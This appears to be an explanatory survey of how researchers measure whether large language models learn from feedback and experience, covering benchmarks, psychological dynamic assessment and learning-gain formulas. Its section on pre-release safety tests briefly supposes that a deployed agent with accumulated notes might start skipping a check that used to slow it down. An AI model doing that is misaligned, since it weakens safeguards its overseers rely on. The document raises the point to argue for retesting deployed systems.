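# Evaluating How Large Language Models Learn

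## What it means for a language model to learn

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers train it by running an enormous quantity of text through the program and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. Further training turns the model into an assistant that answers questions, writes code and operates other software. Evaluators usually measure its capabilities with a static benchmark, such as MMLU or HELM, which is a fixed set of questions that the model answers without carrying anything over from one to the next.

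Evaluating how a model learns means measuring how much its results change after examples, corrections or practice, whereas a static benchmark measures what the model can do when it is tested.

Learning, in this sense, is a change in performance caused by experience. Performance can be almost anything an evaluator is able to score, such as accuracy, profit in a game, or the number of database queries a system needs before it can answer. It is harder to establish that experience caused the change, since scores may climb through a series of problems only because the later problems are easier. A high score may also involve no learning. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) points out that a strong system can do well from start to finish without using anything it met along the way, while a weaker one improves steadily and still ends up behind. Learning in this sense also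 includes changes for the worse, as when a system draws the wrong lesson from its first attempt and does worse on its second.

*Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three forms of experience: an instructor's guidance, abstract concepts such as rules and definitions, and the record of a model's own earlier interactions. That record often includes feedback, which is information about an attempt that the model receives afterward, such as a verdict, a critique, an error message or a game score.

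### Where the experience is kept

Suppose a company writes 14 March 2026 as 26-C-14, using two digits for the year, a letter for the month, and then the day. The letters follow the alphabet but skip I, which looks too much like the numeral 1, so September is J and December is M. A new employee would learn this format in a morning. A language model can store it in any of three places.

One way a language model can learn is from its current input, also called its context, which is everything the model processes before it replies, including instructions, documents and the conversation so far. A zero-shot prompt contains the request and no examples ("write 5 December 2026 in the company's format"), so the model can only guess the format. A few-shot prompt adds a few worked examples before the same request, such as 14 March as 26-C-14 and 2 October as 26-K-02. If the answers improve, the model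 has shown in-context learning, a change in behaviour caused by material in the input while the weights stay the same. *Continual Learning Exam* (CLE Team, 2026) traces the first broad demonstration of in-context learning in large language models to work published in 2020.

In-context learning is fast and takes little compute, but it lasts only as long as the text stays in the input. In a new conversation, the model has to guess again. Inputs also have a maximum length, and when a long session approaches it, the software around the model may replace the history with a shorter summary so that work can continue. This process, called compaction, can lose details. For example, if the summary records "months are letters" but omits that the letter I is skipped, the model will use the right letters through August and the wrong ones from September on.

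What a model learns lasts longer when it is stored in the weights. A developer could train the model further on a few thousand of the company's documents. This is in-weights learning, a change in behaviour caused by updating the weights through training. Afterwards the model might write 26-M-05 in any conversation, even one that contains no example of the format. It might also start using letters for months in correspondence that has nothing to do with the company. Research from 1989, cited by the CLE Team, showed that successive updates to a neural network's shared weights could overwrite what it had learned before, an effect now called catastrophic forgetting. There is a tension between plasticity, which is how well a system takes in new information, and stability, which is how well it keeps and reuses what it learned earlier. Most models in everyday use have frozen weights, meaning that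 training ends before release and nothing a user types alters them.

The remaining option is to keep notes outside the model. For example, a text file could contain the line "dates: year, month letter, day; letters skip I". The harness, the software that controls what the model sees, which tools it has and what it keeps, can copy that line into the input at the start of each new session. Harnesses manage notes in quite different ways. Among the systems that Asawa and colleagues compared, one has the model revise a notepad at every turn, another (Mem0) automatically extracts memories and fetches the ten that seem most relevant, and a third (ACE) maintains a playbook and updates it after each problem.

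A file on a disk has no effect on a frozen model until the harness puts its contents into the input. The model must then use those contents through in-context learning. The CLE Team describe a learner as a pair (θ, s), where θ stands for the weights and s for everything the harness retains. At each step n, experience turns (θₙ, sₙ) into (θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁). With frozen weights the new pair is (θₙ, sₙ₊₁), so all lasting change is in s.

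This complicates the claim that a *model* learned something. The system under test is usually a model plus a harness, and it can fail at several points. The model may never write the date rule down, or may write it down wrongly. The harness may fetch a different note. Or the rule may be in the input and the model may still write September as I. A single final score does not distinguish between these failures.

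### Running a system with and without its past

Researchers usually isolate the effect of experience by running the same system twice, once starting each problem afresh (a stateless run) and once carrying over experience from earlier problems (a stateful run).

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares stateful and stateless runs of five AI agents on series of small machine-learning research problems, normally with 30 minutes for each problem. In the stateful runs, each agent continued in the same session and working folder, so the conversation, code, files and experimental results remained available. In the stateless runs, each agent started every problem in a new session with a clean folder. Both kinds of run used the same problems, model and time limit, and the weights never changed. The gain is a system's score with experience minus its score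 without it.

Their result also depends heavily on the choice of performance measure. A quarter of the way through the time allowed, agents with experience from earlier problems led those without it by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five agents still did better with experience. Experience helped agents find good solutions sooner but did not reliably improve their final solutions. For four of the agents, the comparison rests on a single pair of runs, so the early lead is much more credible than the small differences at the end. In a further experiment, Qin and colleagues varied the notes that agents received from earlier problems. Relevant insights changed how the agents began and what they tried, again without consistently improving the final result. They conclude that retaining knowledge and using it well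 are separate capabilities.

A gain is only possible if the problems have something in common. Evaluators therefore build in hidden structure, which consists of unstated regularities that a test's problems share and that the system must infer from experience. Asawa and colleagues have a system answer 40 questions about a database of product reviews whose labels they obscured. A column named "vrf" records whether a purchase was verified. Prices for electronics are in whole cents, while other product groups use dollars. As with the date format, but on a larger scale, a system that has worked out the conventions can answer later questions with fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, the evaluators rename tables and reformat columns, and some of what the system has learned then hurts its performance. Transfer is the general term for the effect, good or bad, of experience with one problem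 on performance on a different one.

A learning curve plots score against the amount of experience. In a game, the natural unit of experience is the episode, one complete attempt from start to final score.

### Test, teach, retest

Psychologists had the same difficulty with people long before. *Differential Effects of Social and Digital Feedback Interventions* explains that psychologists call most reasoning tests static because they present items in a fixed order and give no feedback. These tests measure what a child has already learned, so a child who has had poor schooling can get the same mark as one who struggles to learn.

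The alternative, dynamic assessment, includes teaching in the test. *Learning Potential in Narrative Writing* attributes its development to the sociocultural theory of the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky and the work of Reuven Feuerstein in the 1970s. Vygotsky contributed the idea of the zone of proximal development, the gap between what a child can do alone and what the child can do with help from someone more capable. Dynamic assessment usually consists of a pre-test, training, and a post-test. According to *Gifted and Average-Ability Children’s Potential for Solving Analogy Items*, the pre-test measures the child's actual level and the post-test measures the potential level.

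Feuerstein set out his own version, the Learning Potential Assessment Device, in a 1979 book. Feuerstein, Falik and Feuerstein (2023), in *The Learning Potential Assessment Device*, describe its aim as a shift from what a person can do now to what that person can become able to do. The examiner teaches general concepts rather than just coaching people on the answers. When someone describes a pattern puzzle as "green and black lines", the examiner steers them towards the concepts of colour and shape, because later puzzles will need those concepts for different elements. Feuerstein, Falik and Feuerstein do not treat the result as the person's limit, since other help on another day might have brought out more. The same caution applies to a language model that fails to improve after a lesson, because the lesson may have been a bad one.

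A child cannot be un-taught, so a psychologist who wants to know what would have happened without the training needs a comparison group of other children. A frozen model can take the post-test in a fresh session without the lesson, which gives evaluators of language models a far cleaner control. But the child keeps whatever was learned, while the model loses what it learned from a few-shot prompt when the conversation ends. Feuerstein and colleagues call a change "structural" only if it has some permanence and spreads to other tasks, so learning from such a prompt would not qualify.

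### Learning as efficiency

A retest shows how much a learner has improved, but not how many examples it needed. Two systems may both end up writing the company's dates perfectly, one after two examples and the other after two thousand.

Cost is central to the definition of intelligence that François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed in 2019. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task says little about the intelligence of the system that has it, because developers can "buy" skill with built-in knowledge or with unlimited training data. What counts is skill-acquisition efficiency. Schematically, each task contributes

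skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the intelligence of a system is the average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much each task matters.

Chollet defines these terms through the lengths of computer programs, starting with the shortest program that performs the task well enough. *Priors* are the share of that program that the system already supplies before any training on the task. *Experience* is the relevant and new information the system receives during training, added up step by step. Repeating what the system has already absorbed adds nothing to this total, but repetition counts if a slow learner still needs it. *Generalisation difficulty* depends on a second program, the shortest one that handles every training case perfectly. It is the portion of the first program that is still missing, given the second program and the system's starting knowledge.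 The difficulty is zero if the simplest rule that fits the training cases also works on future cases.

If all the examples of the date format fall between January and August, the simplest rule that fits them is to give the first month the first letter, the second month the second letter, and so on. That rule fails in September because the format skips the letter I. Without the skipped letter, the format would have no generalisation difficulty, since the simple rule would work all year. A model whose training data included part-numbering schemes that leave out I might apply the skip at once. Its answers would be excellent, but they would add little to its score under Chollet's formula because the success came from priors.

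Nobody can calculate this formula for a large language model. There is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job, and Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge would be impractical. He recommends comparing systems with similar priors instead, but that is hard to do when a model has trained on a large part of the internet. Evaluators can more practically test models on things their training could not have supplied. Asawa and colleagues require this of their tasks because a system that learns would otherwise look the same as one that already knew. The ARC puzzles come from Chollet's 2019 paper, and *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) still defines intelligence as efficiency.

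Unlike later work, Chollet's formalism makes the simplifying assumption that a system starts each new task with only its built-in knowledge and carries nothing over from the previous one. Chollet notes that the definitions could be extended to lifelong learning.

### Why the question became prominent

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., October 2025) proposes a way to score how close an AI system comes to the abilities of a well-educated adult. Its framework draws on a leading theory of human cognition and covers ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%. GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it.

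The tests behind that score of zero involve things people do without much effort. In one, the evaluator introduces several fictional people with a few details each and, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, asks which one is the botanist. In another, the evaluator teaches the system a named cipher and later asks for a message in it. The evaluator must ask the questions in a new session, with external tools such as internet search turned off.

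A model with frozen weights and no memory files must score zero under these conditions, because it cannot carry anything into a new session. The zero is therefore better evidence about how developers build such systems than about how well the models learn from their input. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that people work around the gap with very long inputs, such as entire codebases. They consider this an expensive stopgap that fails once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. The project's web page lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the figures do not describe the models of late 2026.

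Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weighting because a system with no memory at all loses only ten points in a hundred. Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information between sessions deserves to be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues partly share this concern. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall with zero for memory storage would have a kind of "amnesia", and they advise publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

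In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) collect remarks from August 2025 in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind named memory as a key missing capability and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that people want it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested training models to learn better within their context, or even updating their weights during use. Khoja, a co-author of the AGI definition, and Hiscott expected that continual learning would need a breakthrough and that ordinary engineering would close most of the other gaps in the framework.

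Three benchmarks for continual learning came out in 2026: *Continual Learning Bench* in June, *Continual Learning Exam* in October, and the study by Qin and colleagues in November. All three tested systems with frozen weights, so their results show what a model and its harness can do with context and notes, but not whether lasting changes to the weights would work better.

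## What static benchmarks measure and what they leave out

A static benchmark's percentage score depends on several design decisions, some of which rule out learning. MMLU and HELM are well-documented examples.

### How MMLU and HELM produce a score

MMLU covers 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected its 15,908 multiple-choice questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US medical licensing exam (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*). The test uses 14,079 of them, and another five per subject serve as worked examples.

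One anatomy question asks which term describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state. The options are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis. The prompt begins with a line announcing multiple-choice questions about anatomy. Up to five example anatomy questions follow with their correct letters, then the new question and the word "Answer:". The model's answer is whichever letter, A, B, C or D, it gives the highest probability. The next question goes into a new prompt with the same examples. The score is the percentage of correct answers over the whole test. Random guessing would earn 25%, and the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, scored 43.9%.

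*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar procedure to a wider range of tasks. Its 16 core "scenarios" include summarising news articles, answering questions about stories and detecting toxic comments. Where a scenario calls for worked examples, every prompt contains the same five. HELM uses at most 1,000 questions per scenario and repeats the run three times with different sets of examples, to measure how much the choice of examples affects the results. Besides accuracy, it measures six other qualities, including how well a model handles typing errors and how often its output is toxic.

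The scenarios use different scoring scales, so HELM compares models head to head. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes the aggregate score, the mean win rate. If a model is more accurate than 24 of the 29 other models on one scenario, its win rate there is 83%, and its mean win rate is the average across all scenarios. Adding models to the comparison can therefore change a model's win rate even though the model itself is the same.

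Before HELM, the average model had been tested on only 17.9% of its core scenarios, often under different conditions from other models. Liang and colleagues raised that to 96% for 30 models, under standardised conditions. They also found that test conditions can greatly change a score. The model OPT scored 79.1% on a test of common sense when each answer option had its own prompt without worked examples, but 30.2%, close to guessing, when all the options appeared together after five examples.

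### What independent scoring removes

In symbols, an accuracy score of this kind is

score = [c(q₁; θ, E) + c(q₂; θ, E) + … + c(q_N; θ, E)] ÷ N

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is a question, θ stands for the model's weights and E for the fixed examples. Nothing in the term for question 500 depends on the first 499. An evaluator could shuffle the questions, or send them all at the same moment to 14,079 copies of the model, and expect the same score.

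By contrast, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapts for language models a card-sorting test that psychologists use to measure mental flexibility. The model must match a card to one of four others by colour, shape or number. It isn't told which of these counts, only whether each match was right. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. The same card can have one correct answer on turn 8 and another on turn 20, so the test depends on the order of the turns. A model earns 5 ÷ g for each rule it completes, where g is the number of guesses it needed.

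The test requires feedback, because the model cannot know the rule without it, and memory, which the evaluators supply by including the earlier moves in the input. The full record of moves also lets them see how a model fails. Weaker models working from images made most of their errors after finding the right rule, when they either stopped following it or returned to one that the feedback had ruled out. A percentage of correct answers to unrelated questions could not show whether a model had failed to find a rule or had found it and failed to keep following it.

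Static benchmarks also don't test how well a model chooses what to try. An MMLU question includes all the information the model will get. In the test by Asawa and colleagues, a system exploring an unfamiliar database must decide which queries would be most informative, and a poor choice leaves it with less to learn from.

### Two models that both score 70%

Suppose two models each get 70% of a certain kind of task right at first. Both then attempt ten such tasks, with feedback after each one. The first model stays at 70%, and the second improves to 90%. At those rates, the first model would fail 300 of the next thousand tasks and the second would fail 100.

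A static benchmark gives both models 70% because it measures only their initial performance, before they have had a chance to learn from the task. Adding questions would make this measurement more precise, but it would not show how either model learns. On a benchmark the size of MMLU, a score of 70% has a statistical uncertainty of about 0.4 percentage points.

A static test can even rank a model above one that would outperform it after a few attempts. A third model that scores 75% on every attempt would beat the improving model on a static test. But if the improving model's score rises evenly from 70% on its first attempt to 90% on its tenth, it is ahead from the fourth attempt on.

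Experience can also make a system worse. *MC-EvoBench* (2026), a test of agents in the video game Minecraft, reports immediate ability and the effect of experience separately. On tasks that involve making a wooden tool, agents without prior material averaged a stage-completion score of 0.32, while agents that received material from a related earlier task averaged 0.20. These averages come from only five matched runs, and agents that received a shuffled version of the material scored 0.24, so the results don't establish that the material's content caused the drop. Still, a test of immediate ability alone would have produced only the 0.32 score and could not have shown that experience might hurt. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) plots learning curves for eleven models that play unfamiliar games over many episodes, which show how each model's performance changes with experience.

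### High scores and prior knowledge

Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU to measure knowledge that a model acquired in training, so a model that learned a lot from its training text should do well. An MMLU score is not a reliable sign of how the model will handle unfamiliar problems. In Chollet's terms, the score mixes skill with priors.

Contamination, where test questions or close copies of them end up in the training data, makes this worse. Liang and colleagues could not check most of their 30 models for it because developers had not disclosed the training data. Public test sets are also easy to train on deliberately. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) created "cheating" models by training them on the ten scenarios of a smaller version of HELM.

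Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, cites results from SciEval, a science benchmark that generates some of its questions afresh. GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of the publicly available physics questions and 26% of the newly generated ones. Fodor reads the gap as a sign of extensive contamination, though the two sets might also differ in difficulty.

Memorising a question does not always help a model answer it. In *Large Language Models Could Be Rote Learners*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) counted an MMLU question as memorised if a model could reproduce its answer options word for word from the question alone. By this measure, three older open models with about seven billion weights each had memorised 6.5% to 7% of the questions. Their accuracy was on average 47.2% lower on the memorised questions than on the rest, even though the memorised ones appeared to be relatively easy. An evaluator therefore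 could not correct these models' scores for contamination by subtracting a few points. Larger models may behave differently.

### From a score to an ability

Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures the quality it claims to measure. The construct is a quality nobody can observe directly, such as a person's intelligence or openness to experience, or a model's mathematical reasoning.

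In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure appeared in 53.4% of the papers. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Many published rankings may therefore rest on differences that a second run would not reproduce.

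One way to check validity is to compare benchmarks with each other. Two reasoning tests should rank models similarly, and they should agree less closely with tests of other things. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran this check on 56 benchmarks and 53 models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as benchmarks within each group agreed with one another, so the rankings gave no grounds for treating reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities. Among safety benchmarks, even those with the same label, such as bias or refusal, often agreed only weakly.

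A benchmark's label can be misleading about what the benchmark measures. One item in BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, describes Maria and John as often going to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A prejudiced model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with results on reasoning benchmarks than with results on other bias benchmarks. In one analysis, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared stated purpose did.

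These findings make a static score weaker evidence of broad ability, and it is weaker still as evidence of learning. Desai and colleagues included only single-turn tasks, to limit computing costs, so none of their 56 benchmarks gives a model a second attempt. A benchmark presented as a test of learning needs the same scrutiny. If it ranks models differently from MMLU, it may be measuring learning, familiarity with a particular game, or mostly noise.

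### Two meanings of "dynamic"

Researchers call a benchmark dynamic in two senses, and only one has to do with learning.

In the more common sense of "dynamic", a benchmark's questions change. Dynabench asks people to write questions that current models get wrong, and LiveBench regularly replaces old questions with new ones. Liang and colleagues call HELM a "living benchmark" because they intended to keep adding scenarios, metrics and models, and *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as dynamic for this reason. New questions make contamination less likely and keep a test from becoming too easy. But each model still answers each question without any experience of the others. If scores on LiveBench rise over a year, the likely reason is that developers have released better models, not that any model learned while taking the test.

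In the other sense, the system under test may change. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) gives an agent a fixed language model and a growing store of Python tools, written strategies and notes. The agent may revise the store as it gains experience in an environment. At successive checkpoints, the evaluators measure its score on tasks it did not practise on and count the model calls used for learning, including those for revisions that the system rejected.

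Each checkpoint in this design resembles a small static test. The design measures learning by repeating that test after the system's store has changed. Many learning tests therefore require static scoring.

### Do few-shot prompts already measure learning?

Both benchmarks use few-shot prompts, so in-context learning could contribute to their scores. On MMLU, the largest version of GPT-3 scored about 37.7% without examples and 43.9% with them.

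However, the usual MMLU score is only the 43.9%. It combines what the model already knew with whatever the examples added, so a model that gained nothing from them could get the same score. To measure learning, an evaluator would have to report the difference between the scores with and without the examples.

The content of the examples is another limitation. In HELM's version of the anatomy prompt, one worked example is about the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. This doesn't help the model answer the test question, which is about the word for keeping the body in its normal state. The example can show the model that the answer should be a single letter, and perhaps that the topic is anatomy. For classification tasks, HELM picks examples that cover the most common answer categories, which also helps show the model what form an answer should take.

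A comparison by Desai and colleagues fits this reading. They gave models no worked examples, while HELM did. On ten benchmarks shared with HELM, their model rankings still agreed well with HELM's, with an average correlation of 0.74 (1 would be perfect agreement). On four others, which required models to write an answer that exactly matched the expected text, the correlation was only 0.25, probably because HELM's examples had shown models how to format their answers. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both datasets.

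A few-shot prompt can test learning if the examples teach something new and the evaluator varies how many there are. MMLU and HELM hold the examples constant to compare models under equal conditions, so their scores combine anything a model learns from the examples with what it could already do.

### Would a static score predict learning anyway?

A more serious objection is that static scores might predict learning so well that nobody needs to measure it separately. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the rest, a pattern psychologists summarise with a single "general factor".

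Researchers look for such a factor in models by making a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then calculate the single number per model that accounts for the most variation in the table. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one such number accounted for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, including MMLU. The typical figure for people is 40% to 60%. Haznitrama and colleagues obtained 75% with 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports almost 70%, with up to two further factors worth keeping.

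Part of this pattern comes from the choice of models. Krakauer points out that early models are bad at everything and late ones good at everything, which pushes all the correlations up. Size has a similar effect. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found an average correlation of 0.64 between 19 reasoning tasks, which fell to 0.48 after adjusting for the number of weights in each model. The general factor may also be weakening. On a set of four benchmarks, Krakauer's figure fell from 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% for those from September 2024 on, when models trained to reason at length appeared. But the later group contains just four models, too few to establish a trend.

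The objection depends on static scores predicting *improvement*. Even a factor that explained everything in these tables would not show that they do, because the tables consist largely of static scores.

*Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) provides some. It measures improvement as

(best score with feedback − first score) ÷ (1 − first score)

which is the share of the available room that a model gains. A model that rises from 70% to 90% gets 0.67, and one that stays at 70% gets 0. Across tasks, the average correlation between first score and improvement was 0.50. It was 0.97 on one set of coding problems and 0.24 on a set of mathematics problems.

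A correlation of 0.50 makes a static score a poor substitute for a learning test, whereas 0.97 would make it an excellent one. If the relationship is roughly linear, models with identical static scores would still vary in improvement about 87% as much as models in general. The models in this experiment generated their own feedback, so the correlation may partly reflect stronger models being better critics of their own work. Taking the best score also hides any later decline.

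Other evidence is mixed. Model rankings on the learning benchmark by Hu and colleagues had a correlation of at most 0.66 with rankings on nine existing benchmarks. But the learning benchmark reports win rates in games, which depend on initial skill as well as learning, so the modest agreement could have causes other than differences in learning. Haznitrama and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between their overall score and an average of standard benchmarks, but for only ten models, and card sorting is just one of the three tests in that score. *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models improved more slowly than people in word-based games, regardless of the models' scores on static benchmarks.

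A high static score is a reason to expect better learning, but how strong a reason varies greatly from task to task. It cannot replace measuring learning directly, particularly when choosing between models with similar scores. A correlation between static scores and learning also does not show how much the models improve, because their ranking could be the same whether they all gained two points or twenty.

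### Safety tests before release

Developers and regulators use benchmark results to decide whether a model is safe to release and which rules apply to it. Kearns notes that the European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which assessors may use benchmarks to judge.

An assessment made up of static tests describes a system with no deployment experience. In the CLE Team's notation, where θ is the weights and s is the retained material, the assessment examines (θ, s₀), but after months of work the system in use is (θ, sₙ). The weights may be identical, but the harness may now supply notes about a company's computers, strategies that worked, and tools that the agent wrote for itself. With those tools, the agent might be able to complete a dangerous task that it could not complete when it was assessed. It might also have started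 skipping a check that used to slow it down, or have become more careful after a mistake.

How much this matters depends on the product. A chatbot without memory starts every conversation in the state that the evaluators tested, so their results remain relevant, although a long conversation can still change its behaviour. For an agent that keeps its notes, evaluators could repeat the safety tests after it has done realistic work for a while, using a copy of its accumulated notes. They would also need better safety tests, because Desai and colleagues found that many existing ones agree only weakly with each other.

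## How learning is computed from a series of scores

To measure learning directly, evaluators need at least two scores and a rule for comparing them. Some compare a system's later scores with its earlier ones. Others compare its scores with those from a second run in which it had less experience or none. The choice of rule can change whether a system looks like a fast or slow learner.

### Comparing later scores with earlier ones

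*EvaLearn* (2025) gives a model 182 sequences of seven related problems, such as sliding-tile puzzles of different sizes. In its feedback setting, the model sees its earlier answers in the sequence and a grader's comments on them. Accuracy at position m is the share of sequences in which the model solved problem m:

Acc(m) = [y(1, m) + y(2, m) + … + y(182, m)] ÷ 182

where y(n, m) is 1 if the model got problem m of sequence n right and 0 if it didn't. The seven values form a learning curve. A straight line fitted to them, Acc(m) ≈ k·m + b, has a slope k, which estimates how much accuracy rises with each further problem. The fit picks the k and b that minimise the sum of squared vertical distances between the line and the points.

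The slope of a series of scores doesn't measure how high the scores are. A model that is right 90% of the time at every position has a slope of zero, and so does one that is right 10% of the time.

Post-warm-up accuracy leaves out the first K problems of each sequence and averages the rest:

Acc after warm-up = correct answers after problem K ÷ [182 × (7 − K)]

*EvaLearn* also reports the average position of the first correct answer, counted as 8 if no answer is correct, and the average length of the longest unbroken run of correct answers. Suppose a model's results in one sequence are wrong, right, wrong, right, right, right, wrong. Its first correct answer is at position 2, and its longest run is 3. With K = 3, its post-warm-up accuracy is 3 out of 4, compared with 4 out of 7 for the whole sequence.

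A model that solves everything from the start gets the best possible value on all three measures without learning anything. An evaluator can therefore detect learning only by comparing these values with the results of a stateless run.

The slope is a purer measure of learning, but it is noisy. With 182 sequences and accuracy near 50%, the standard error from chance alone is about 3.7 percentage points for each point on the curve and about 0.7 percentage points per problem for the slope. A slope below roughly 1.4 points per problem, or about 8 points from the first problem to the seventh, is therefore hard to distinguish from zero. For mathematics, which has only 17 sequences, the threshold is about 4.6 points per problem.

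*Learn2Play Bench* applies similar measures to repeated episodes of a single game. It converts each score to a percentage of a reference score for that game, then averages each episode's scores across three independent trials. Its Learning Gain is the average of the last k episodes minus the average of the first k, where k is half the number of episodes, rounded down, up to a maximum of 3. For example, k is 2 for a game with five episodes and 3 for a game with ten. This is a first-to-last gain, with no comparison to a separate run without the experience.

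Take the episode scores 20, 30, 50, 55 and 60. The first-to-last gain is

(55 + 60) ÷ 2 − (20 + 30) ÷ 2 = 57.5 − 25 = 32.5

For the slope, each score gets a weight equal to its distance from the middle episode, and the sum of the squared weights goes underneath:

(−2×20 − 1×30 + 0×50 + 1×55 + 2×60) ÷ (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) = 105 ÷ 10 = 10.5

The system improved by about 10.5 points per episode. Neither result would change if the score in the third episode were 0 or 100.

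A system that works the game out after one attempt might score 20, 60, 60, 60 and 60. It is plainly the faster learner, yet its first-to-last gain is only 20 and its slope only 8, because it had already improved by the second episode, which counts as part of the "before". Its average score is higher, at 52 against 43. *Learn2Play Bench* also reports average and peak scores. Without them, readers could mistake a system that learned almost at once for one that learned little.

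Slopes also depend on the number of episodes. A score that rises evenly from 20 to 60 has a slope of 10 points per episode over five episodes and 4.4 over ten. *Learn2Play Bench* averages the slopes of five-episode and ten-episode games, giving the longer and harder games three times the weight. Its overall slope is therefore useful for ranking systems but doesn't describe progress in any single game.

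### Comparing a system with itself without the experience

The stateful and stateless runs introduced earlier avoid the problem with the fast learner. In the benchmark by Asawa and colleagues, the gain on problem t is

g(t) = stateful score on t − stateless score on t

A hard problem is hard in both runs, so its difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose both systems in the game example would have scored 20 in every episode without their experience. The fast learner's average gain is then 32 and the slower one's is 23, which ranks them correctly.

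Raw gains are hard to combine across tasks, because one task may pay out in poker chips and another in the accuracy of a sales forecast. Asawa and colleagues therefore divide by the room for improvement that the system had:

normalised gain = (average stateful score − average stateless score) ÷ (maximum score − average stateless score)

Education researchers used this kind of measure earlier, and Asawa and colleagues cite Richard Hake's 1998 survey of about six thousand physics students. The improvement measure in *Chain-of-Experience*, described in the previous section, has the same form, with a maximum of 1.

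Here are three invented systems on a task with a maximum score of 1:

| System | Without experience | With experience | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.02 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 0.09 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.29 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 0.40 |

After both models have had their experience, A still scores well above B, but B learned far more. C ranks as the best learner of the three, even though its score rose by 0.02, the same as A's.

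C's normalised gain of 0.40 means that experience removed two-fifths of its remaining failures, cutting its failure rate from 5% to 3%. That could matter a lot on a task where failures have serious consequences. But dividing by 0.05 also multiplies any measurement error by twenty. If C's stateless score were off by 0.01 in either direction, its normalised gain would be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.50, while the same error would move B's only between 0.28 and 0.30. Losses can distort results even more, because normalised gain can't exceed 1 but has no lower limit. If experience lowered C's score to 0.75, its normalised gain would be −4, enough to dominate an average over several tasks.

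Asawa and colleagues guard against this by including only tasks on which systems start well below the maximum. But the maximum can be uncertain. For their poker task, they estimated it at 9.49 big blinds (a standard bet) per hand by simulating an expert who knows each opponent's strategy but not the hidden cards. If better play is possible, the denominator is too small and every positive normalised gain on that task is too large.

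Normalised reward, reported alongside normalised gain, replaces the system's own stateless score in the formula with that of one fixed model, GPT-5.4. It measures how well the system performs after learning, on a scale that doesn't shift when new systems join the ranking. The two figures can differ widely. One notepad system had a normalised gain of 18.2% and a normalised reward of 3.5%. According to a summary of a conference talk by Asawa, published by AI Engineer (2026), both figures should be reported together, along with the cost of running the system.

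A stateless run is not the only possible baseline. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has models play a little-known board game repeatedly and take notes, and compares a long run with a cut-down one:

learning score = better of the last two playthroughs in a ten-playthrough run − better of the two playthroughs in a separate run of two

In the long run, the first eight playthroughs are for learning only. In the short run, the model's goal is to score as high as possible immediately. The formula takes the better of two results from each run, so neither run gets more chances at a lucky game. The model can still learn between the two playthroughs of the short run, so the learning score measures the value of eight additional playthroughs. A model that mastered the game in one playthrough would get a learning score near zero.

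### Measuring what a system keeps

None of these measures shows whether a system can still do the things it learned first. For that, the evaluator has to go back and test them again. Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal (2025), in *SWE-Bench-CL*, propose a set of measures for agents that fix a series of bugs in the same software project. After each new task, the evaluator retests the agent on the earlier ones. Write a(i, j) for the score on task j after the agent has worked through task i, and N for the number of tasks. Then

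plasticity = [a(1, 1) + a(2, 2) + … + a(N, N)] ÷ N

forgetting = average, over every task j except the last, of [best score on j up to and including its own turn − a(N, j)]

stability = 1 − forgetting

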